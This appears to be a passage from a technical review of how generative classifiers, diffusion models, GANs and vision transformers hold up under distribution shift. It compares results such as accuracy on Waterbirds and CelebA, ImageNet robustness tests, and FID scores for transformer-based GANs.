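Four of Li and colleagues' five datasets contain a spurious cue, which predicts the label in most of the training data but not in every group. In CelebA, the task is recognising blond hair, and very few of the blond people are men. A classifier that treats "man" as evidence against blond hair will have good average accuracy but fail on blond men. Li and colleagues therefore report accuracy on the worst-performing group. For Camelyon, a set of tissue slides, they instead report accuracy on slides from a hospital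 absent from training.

| Dataset | Ordinary training: familiar → shifted | Best discriminative method: shifted | Generative: familiar → shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% → 32.2% | 32.9% | 96.8% → 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% → 50.5% | 68.9% | 91.2% → 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% → 78.3% | 78.3% | 98.3% → 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1% → 27.5% | 31.8% | 62.8% → 35.8% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 90.6% → 53.3% | 58.1% | 79.8% → 61.4% |

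The generative classifier was the most accurate under all five shifts. The "best discriminative method" column includes techniques designed to reduce reliance on spurious cues. The best of these techniques came within half a point of the generative classifier on CelebA but was at least 46 points behind on Waterbirds.

The generative classifiers showed effective robustness on CelebA and CivilComments, and possibly on Camelyon, where the results were noisy. On Waterbirds and FMoW, they followed the same trend as the discriminative classifiers, so their better results on shifted data came with better results on familiar data. However, on CivilComments, the generative classifier was 11 points less accurate on familiar comments than ordinary training.

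Li and colleagues also checked whether model size could explain the results. Their diffusion model had 395 million parameters and a ResNet-50 has 26 million, but larger ResNets didn't close the performance gap. The diffusion model had one advantage from outside data, a pretrained encoder that compressed its images. With a simple encoder fitted only to each dataset, its accuracy under shift rose from 90.8% to 93.8% on Camelyon but fell from 79.4% to 61.7% on Waterbirds, which is still far above the discriminative methods.

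The best-controlled test used text. Li and colleagues trained the same transformer on CivilComments with different objectives. It scored 35.7% on the worst group when trained discriminatively, to predict the label from the comment, and 61.4% when trained generatively, to predict the comment from the label. The change of objective caused this gap, but the gap overstates the practical benefit because a discriminative transformer better suited to the task reached 53.3%.

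### The shortcut argument

Li and colleagues explain these results by what each objective requires a model to learn. The task in Waterbirds is to classify birds as waterbirds or landbirds, and most waterbirds in the training set appear in front of water. A discriminative classifier can use the water as a shortcut. If it soon gives these images the correct label with probability 0.99, the gradient at its output under the usual loss is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, compared with 0.5 when it was guessing. These images then have little effect on training, so the classifier may never learn much about the birds.

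A generative model can't reduce its loss very far by learning only about water, because the loss also covers the beak, wings and feathers. Measurements on CivilComments supported this. The gradient from comments that fitted the spurious pattern soon almost vanished in the discriminative model but remained strong in the generative one.

Learning about the bird doesn't ensure that the classifier gives it more weight than the water. Li and colleagues studied this in an artificial problem with labels −1 and +1. A core feature equals the label plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, and a spurious feature agrees with the label 90% of the time. For a classifier that knew these distributions exactly, a core value of 1 would add 2/0.15², or about 89, to the log odds of label +1. The spurious feature could add or subtract only log 9, or about 2.2, so the core feature would easily outweigh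 it when the two disagreed.

In experiments by Li and colleagues, a simple generative classifier gave the spurious feature almost no weight after as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression, a discriminative method, needed thousands. But when they raised the standard deviation of the core feature to 0.6, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression on both familiar and shifted data. The advantage therefore depends on the core feature reliably predicting the label.

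### Snow and cartoons

*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite with a different kind of shift. The team used Stable Diffusion to create images of ImageNet classes, gradually increased effects such as snow or a cartoon style, and measured the average drop in accuracy from the unaltered images.

| Classifier trained on ImageNet | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| DiT diffusion classifier | 0.106 |
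| Supervised vision transformer | 0.07 |
| MAE (self-supervised vision transformer) | 0.05 |

The diffusion classifier's accuracy fell by 10.6 percentage points, about twice as much as MAE's, and its disadvantage grew as the effects became stronger. It was also less accurate than the discriminative models on the shifted images, so a higher starting accuracy doesn't fully explain its larger drop.

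This is consistent with the shortcut argument, which concerns cues that stop predicting the label. Snow and cartoon styles also change how the object itself looks. A model that has learned in detail what real dogs look like may assign a low probability to a cartoon dog under every label, including "dog".

The competing classifiers may also have had better training for this test. DiT's only data augmentation was to flip images horizontally, while ImageNet classifiers usually train on images that have also been cropped, blended or otherwise altered. MAE first learned to fill in hidden parts of images and then trained as an ordinary classifier. Its small drop suggests that a network can benefit from learning to reconstruct images without classifying them generatively. (On CivilComments, however, Li and colleagues found no benefit from training a discriminative classifier to predict the text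 as well.)

The test was also limited. Because diffusion classifiers are slow, Dünkel and colleagues tested DiT on only two of their 14 shifts, with about 12,000 images. They ran it at 256 × 256 pixels, although the earlier ImageNet-A results were 10 points better at 512 × 512. The test images came from a generator, and it is unclear whether that helped or hurt a diffusion classifier.

### Changed backgrounds

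*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) challenges the shortcut argument more directly. It compares Stable Diffusion 2 with OpenCLIP, a model of the same kind as CLIP. Both use the same text encoder. The test used 20 classes from ImageNet-B, a dataset that includes versions of each photograph with an altered background. Fathi and colleagues added versions with the background removed.

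| Accuracy | Original | Background colour changed | Background texture changed | Background removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 91.4% | 76.8% | 72.4% | 81.3% |
| OpenCLIP | 97.5% | 92.0% | 90.1% | 97.1% |

Stable Diffusion lost 15 points when the background's colour changed and 19 when its texture changed, while OpenCLIP lost about 6 and 7. Even with the background removed, Stable Diffusion lost 10 points.

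Fathi and colleagues trace this to how a diffusion classifier sums errors over the whole image, which gives large areas more influence. Suppose a camel stands in snow and fills 20 of an image's 100 pixels. The label "reindeer" adds an error of 1 at each camel pixel, for a total of 20. The label "camel" biases the network towards a sandy background, which adds 0.3 at each of the 80 background pixels, for a total of 24. The classifier chooses "reindeer" because its total is lower, even though the network has modelled the camel correctly. If the training set had shown camels in more varied places, the background error might be only 0.1 per pixel, or 8 in total, and the classifier would choose "camel".

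A generative classifier models the whole image, including the background, and can still rely too much on the background. The same effect appeared with objects of different sizes. Stable Diffusion chose the correct caption 95% of the time when the wrong caption misnamed the largest object, but only 59% of the time when it misnamed a smaller one. OpenCLIP's accuracy fell less, from nearly 100% to 77%.

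When an image contained two objects, Stable Diffusion was less likely than OpenCLIP to assign one object's colour or shape to the other.

These results are hard to compare with the 79.4% on Waterbirds because Li and colleagues trained both kinds of classifier on the same bird images, whereas Stable Diffusion and OpenCLIP differ in their training images as well as in how they classify. The studies suggest that diffusion classifiers can avoid some shortcuts that discriminative training encourages, but have their own weakness when the background is large and misleading.

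### Why GANs are hard to use as classifiers

A conditional GAN can generate an image from a latent code z and a label y, but it doesn't provide a useful value for p(x | y), the probability density of an image x given that label. Its latent code has far fewer numbers than an image, so the images it can produce form a thin surface within the space of all images. Almost every real photograph lies off that surface, even under the correct label. The GAN therefore gives it a density of zero under every label, so the densities can't be used to choose between labels.

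A GAN's discriminator doesn't solve the problem, because against a perfect generator its best output is 0.5 for every image that can occur with a given label, whether common or rare.

Alirezaei and Tasdizen (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion*, replaced the missing probability with a distance. For each label, their method searches for the latent code whose output is closest to the image, with a penalty for unlikely codes:

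min over z of ‖G(z, y) − x‖ − β log P(z)

It then chooses the label with the lowest result. With 200 search steps, ten starting points and ten labels, this takes 20,000 steps per image. The classifier was 97.5% accurate on handwritten digits and 84.5% on FashionMNIST clothing images.

Alirezaei and Tasdizen tested it against adversarial attacks but not natural distribution shifts, and they didn't compare it with a diffusion classifier. When attackers designed perturbations on a copy of the classifier, accuracy on the clothing images fell to 77.6% with one copy and 72.1% with another. Defense-GAN scored 58.6% and 47.9% in the same tests. These one-step attacks are much weaker than the adaptive attacks that exposed DiffPure's weaknesses.

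Distance can also be a misleading substitute for probability. Jaini and colleagues tried to classify images by comparing them with reconstructions from Muse, a transformer that generates images by filling in masked tokens. Its accuracy was close to chance even on undistorted images. When Muse couldn't produce a convincing picture for a label, it returned something close to the original, so the wrong label often had the smallest distance. A GAN classifier could fail similarly if its generator can closely copy an image under the wrong label. It could also fail if mode collapse prevents the generator from producing that kind of image under the right label.

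*ZeroDiff++* (2026) compares GANs with diffusion models on unfamiliar classes, but it uses them to generate training data for a separate classifier, and the results are mixed. A direct comparison would train a conditional GAN and a diffusion model on the same images, such as those in Waterbirds, and use each model as a classifier. For each label, it would search for the output closest to the test image, then choose the label with the closest match. With a diffusion model, the search can run over the starting noise, so both models could use the same score.

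## Are transformers more robust than GANs?

The question can't be answered as it stands, because "transformer" names an architecture and "GAN" names a training objective. People who ask it usually mean one of three claims: that transformer networks resist distribution shift better than convolutional ones, that transformers that generate images token by token are more robust than GANs, or that a GAN becomes more robust when its networks are transformers. Researchers have compared transformers with convolutional networks in detail, but mostly as classifiers. Much of the evidence on generators concerns image quality rather than robustness.

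### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

Attention lets a transformer link distant patches of an image in a single layer and adjust those links to each image. If a pole hides the middle of a dog, a transformer could link the head directly to the tail. Many researchers therefore expected transformers to rely less on local texture and to be more robust to changed images.

Early experiments seemed to support this, but Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that these experiments often compared a ResNet-50 of about 25 million parameters with a differently trained transformer of about 86 million. They instead compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million parameters. They trained both models on ImageNet alone for 100 passes, and both reached about 77% accuracy.

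The transformer's lead under adversarial attack disappeared when both models used the same activation function, the non-linear operation between layers. After adversarial training with a budget of 4/255, DeiT-S had a robust accuracy of 40.3% and ResNet-50 had 32.3%. ResNets normally use ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, while transformers use a smooth function called GELU. With GELU, ResNet-50 also reached 40.3%.

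Another attack covers up to a tenth of the image with textured patches. DeiT-S correctly classified 47.7% of these images, and ResNet-50 19.7%. However, DeiT-S was trained with CutMix, which mixes pieces of different images. When ResNet-50 was trained with CutMix and one other form of augmentation, it reached 52.4%.

On other kinds of shifted images, better training narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Stylized-ImageNet replaces an image's texture while keeping its shapes.

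| | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-A accuracy | Stylized-ImageNet accuracy | Mean corruption error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual training | 76.9% | 3.2% | 8.3% | 57.9 |
| ResNet-50, best training found | 75.7% | 6.3% | 10.8% | 52.3 |
| DeiT-S | 76.8% | 12.2% | 13.0% | 48.0 |

ImageNet-A overstates the gap because it consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. The other two tests don't have this bias. Bai and colleagues credited the transformer's attention-based design.

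A year later, two of the same researchers helped to overturn that explanation. Besides using attention, a transformer differs from a ResNet by cutting the image into large patches at the start, letting each layer draw on a wide area, and having fewer activation and normalisation layers. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, added these features to ResNets without adding attention. They trained every network in the table with DeiT's recipe, and all need a similar amount of computation.

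| | ImageNet accuracy | Stylized-ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on sketches | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.4% | 9.9% | 27.7% | 51.2 |
| DeiT-S | 79.8% | 16.2% | 29.1% | 42.8 |
| Updated ResNet | 79.7% | 10.6% | 29.1% | 50.1 |
| Updated ResNet with patches | 78.5% | 17.0% | 32.0% | 44.3 |
| Updated ResNet with all three features | 79.4% | 18.6% | 33.0% | 42.3 |

The last network beat DeiT-S on every shifted test, and the patches alone accounted for about three quarters of its improvement. The transformer's advantage over an ordinary ResNet came from its architecture, but a network without attention could have the same advantage.

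*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) kept the transformer and changed its attention. Student networks learned to copy a teacher's attention patterns almost perfectly. At first, they kept a smaller share of their accuracy under distribution shift than networks that had started from the teacher's weights. Longer training nearly closed this gap in two of three runs, although the attention patterns hardly changed. Adding a penalty that made different patches attend to different places had no detectable effect on robustness. These were small transformers trained on 100 ImageNet classes with a single teacher, so larger models might behave differently.

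*An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) compares ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, with several transformers, each trained in the way that suits it best, as an engineer would do in practice. ConvNeXt-L scored 50.1% on sketches and 58.2% on ImageNet-A, while Swin-L, a transformer of almost the same size, scored 48.9% and 59.5%.

Pinto and colleagues also tested whether attention prevents models from learning shortcuts. They joined a handwritten digit to a photograph so that either half was enough to predict the label. Every model's accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance, when they randomised the digit, but stayed above 95% when they randomised the photograph. Both transformers and convolutional networks had learned to use the digit, which was easier, and ignore the photograph.

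Which architecture is more robust also depends on the type of distribution shift. *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (2022) found Swin more robust when something hid part of the object, and ConvNeXt more robust to changes in the object's size and to unusual viewpoints. The review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) reports that vision transformers are especially vulnerable to phase perturbations, which slightly displace the wave patterns that make up an image.

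Training can change whether a transformer or a convolutional network is more robust. Dünkel and colleagues tested models on snow, cartoon styles and similar effects. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, was more robust than a basic vision transformer but less robust than DeiT3, a transformer with a modern training recipe. Using the same training data for every model doesn't settle which architecture is more robust either. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared versions of CLIP trained on the same data. The transformers were more robust than the ResNets, but they were also more accurate on clean images, and ResNets are an older design.

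Transformers can do much worse than convolutional networks when data are scarce. Oehri and colleagues trained several small networks on about 25,000 medical images of organs. The plain transformer DeiT-Ti had a mean corruption error of 45.9, compared with 30.4 for ResNet-18 and 25.7 for a small ConvNeXt. A transformer designed for robustness reached 24.0.

All these networks are classifiers. GANs have a different task and loss, so even if transformers were clearly more robust in this comparison, that would be little evidence that they are more robust than GANs.

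### Generating images token by token

An autoregressive transformer predicts an image's tokens x₁, x₂ and so on in order, so its loss for a training image x is

−log p(x) = −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Training averages this loss over the training images. The average can't fall below a fixed minimum set by the data, and its distance from that minimum is KL(data ‖ model), the same divergence that a diffusion model's loss can bound.

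This loss directly penalises a model for failing to generate some kinds of training data. Suppose a tenth of the training images are 3s, but the model generates a 3 only once in 10,000 images and is otherwise perfect. Its loss is 0.60 above the minimum. If it generates a 3 only once in a billion images, the excess is 1.7, and this excess grows without limit as the probability of generating a 3 approaches zero.

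The loss penalizes bad images much less. A model that produces perfect digits half the time and static the other half has an excess loss of at most log 2, or 0.69, about the same as the model that almost never draws a 3. A GAN's discriminator would easily detect the static but might not detect the missing 3s. Likelihood training therefore tends to produce models that cover the data but generate some bad images, while adversarial training tends to do the opposite.

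Masked transformers such as MaskGIT hide some of an image's tokens and learn to fill them in, which lets them generate many tokens at once. Every training image contributes to their loss too.

A loss that rewards coverage doesn't ensure varied samples. An autoregressive model is trained to predict each token from the real tokens before it, but it generates from its own earlier tokens, so errors can build up as they do in diffusion sampling. In *CADMA*'s coverage measurements, token-based generators averaged slightly below GANs, though these averages mix models of different ages and sizes.

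Hyun and colleagues compiled a wider comparison on ImageNet images at 256 × 256 pixels. They give only FID for the token-based models, so the comparison covers quality but doesn't measure variety separately or test shifted inputs.

| Generator | Type | Parameters | Network passes per image | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with VQGAN | Autoregressive | 227 million | 1,024 | 26.52 |
| MaskGIT | Masked | 227 million | 8 | 6.18 |
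| VAR-d30 | Autoregressive, coarse to fine | 2 billion | 20 | 1.92 |
| MAR-H | Masked | 943 million | 512 | 1.55 |
| BigGAN | Convolutional GAN | 112 million | 1 | 6.95 |
| StyleGAN-XL | Convolutional GAN | 166 million | 1 | 2.30 |
| GAT | Transformer GAN | 602 million | 1 | 2.18 |

The two best transformers here also have the most parameters, and the worst model in the table is a transformer. The training objectives of the model families also overlap. VQGAN, which converts images to tokens and back, learns partly from a discriminator, and MAR-H uses a small diffusion network to produce its tokens.

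The clearest evidence about token-based transformers on shifted inputs comes from classification and involves no GAN. Parti did worse than two diffusion models. The test on online comments showed that the objective can matter a great deal even with the same architecture.

### GANs built from transformers

*TransGAN* (2021) introduced a GAN with no convolutions in either network. It needed data augmentation, modified normalisation and a different way of encoding each patch's position to counter unstable training. *ViTGAN* (2021) reported the same instability and traced it to the discriminator, whose gradients spiked late in training. The gradient penalties and spectral normalisation that stabilise convolutional GANs did not solve the problem.

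Part of the explanation is that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Suppose three tokens are the single numbers 0, 3 and −3, and each serves as its own query, key and value. The output for the first token is 0. Changing that token to 0.01 moves its output to 0.06. If the other two tokens are 30 and −30, the same change moves the output to 5.9, almost 600 times the change in the input. Attention's sensitivity to small changes grows without limit as the tokens get larger, whereas a convolutional layer's weights set a fixed maximum on its sensitivity. Attention can therefore make a network more sensitive to small changes, although people often expect the opposite from transformers.

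*ViTGAN* replaced the usual product of query and key with the distance between them, which makes attention's output change less sharply with its input. It also adjusted spectral normalisation and let neighbouring patches overlap. On photographs of bedrooms, a basic transformer GAN had an FID of 218. These and other changes improved it to 2.65, compared with 3.25 for StyleGAN2.

The most informative experiment exchanged the generators and discriminators of ViTGAN and StyleGAN2. All four combinations used the same data augmentation on CIFAR-10.

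| FID (lower is better) | StyleGAN2 discriminator | ViTGAN discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 generator | 5.60 | 10.2 |
| ViTGAN generator | 4.57 | 6.66 |

Using a transformer improved results in the generator but worsened them in the discriminator, whichever network it was paired with. Overfitting is a likely reason for the worse results, since a transformer discriminator can more easily memorise a small training set. Augmentation lowered ViTGAN's FID from 30.7 to 8.8, but StyleGAN2's only from 11.1 to 9.9.

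GAT, the large transformer GAN from Hyun and colleagues, had another problem. The early layers of its generator did so little that removing one barely changed the images. To fix this, the generator produces rough images at several depths, and the discriminator compares them with real images after the same amount of noise is added to both. Images from the earliest layers get the most noise, so those layers only have to get the overall structure right. The noise follows the same mixing formula as in diffusion training, but the loss is still adversarial.

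The other problem was scale, because a learning rate that worked for a small GAT made a larger one diverge. Hyun and colleagues fixed this by lowering the rate in proportion to the network's width, and four sizes of GAT then trained stably.

The evidence on mode coverage is modest. GAT only matched StyleGAN-XL in recall after 40 passes through ImageNet, and was ahead after 60. The two GANs also differ in size and in many other ways.

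The ViTGAN experiments and the main GAT experiments measured generation on familiar datasets, so they don't show whether transformers make a GAN more robust to shift. In MRI translation, ResViT, whose generator mixes convolution with attention, lost about as much performance on the second study population as the convolutional Ea-GAN. Attention brought no visible benefit there, though the two GANs also differ in other ways.

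### Separating objective from architecture

The table below sorts some well-known systems by objective and architecture. The columns aren't strict, because many convolutional diffusion models contain a few attention layers.

| | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | BigGAN, StyleGAN2, R3GAN | TransGAN, ViTGAN, GAT |
| Diffusion | DDPM, EDM, latent diffusion (LDM) | DiT |

These pairs come closest to changing only one of the two:

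| What changes | Systems | What the test measured | Result | Well matched? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective, in convolutional networks | NCSN++ trained as a GAN or by diffusion | Speech in louder noise than in training | GAN better | Yes: same network and data |
| Objective, in convolutional networks | ResGAN-v2 and ResDDPM | Rainfall from new global climate models | Mixed | Mostly: the GAN had an extra loss for heavy rain |
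| Architecture, in GANs | StyleGAN2 and ViTGAN | FID on CIFAR-10 | 5.60 and 6.66 | Mostly: same data and augmentation |
| Architecture, in diffusion models | LDM and DiT | FID on ImageNet | 3.60 and 2.27 | No: DiT has 675 million parameters, LDM 400 million |
| Objective, in transformers | GAT and DiT | FID on ImageNet | 2.18 and 2.27 | Partly: similar size, but GAT had help from a pretrained network |

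Only the first two rows contain tests of robustness to distribution shift, and neither includes a transformer. The comparisons in the transformer column are of image quality, on which a GAN and a diffusion model of similar size perform almost equally well.

### Unequal compute and data

Differences in scale make older comparisons between GANs and newer generators hard to interpret. The essay *GANs Didn’t Fail, They Were Abandoned* argues that researchers dropped GANs without showing that they scale worse. After BigGAN in 2018, most of the largest training runs used other kinds of model, and few studies compared GANs with them at equal compute. The essay attributes GANs' reputation for instability largely to old designs and small datasets.

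The essay's main evidence is that BigGAN trained without diverging on JFT-300M, a private collection of about 300 million images, without retuning. The essay's author also helped to train BigGAN and StyleGAN2 on about 110 million mixed images, again without divergence. Those runs are evidence of stability but not of quality, because StyleGAN2 produced little more than blobs, and the BigGAN code had a bug and the model was far from fully trained when the team stopped. The essay also counts it as an advantage that GANs favour good images over full coverage, which concedes that they may leave out more of the data.

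GAT supplies some of the missing evidence. The essay complained that nobody had published a scaling law for any GAN, and Hyun and colleagues have since fitted one:

FID ≈ 3.52 × 10⁵ · C^(−0.456)

where C is the total training compute in billions of operations. Each doubling of compute cuts FID by about 27%. This supports the view that GANs can keep improving with scale. But the larger GAT diverged until its developers changed the learning rate, so scale alone doesn't remove the instability.

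Even with equal compute, GAT would benefit from outside data that DiT didn't use. GAT's discriminator learns to match the features of DINOv2, a network pretrained on far more images than ImageNet contains, and this substantially improved the generator. SiT, a relative of DiT trained with a similar feature-matching technique, reached an FID of 1.42, better than GAT's 2.18, though it needs 500 network passes per image. Outside data could matter even more in a test of distribution shift, because DINOv2's training data may include sketches or rare animals that are missing from ImageNet.
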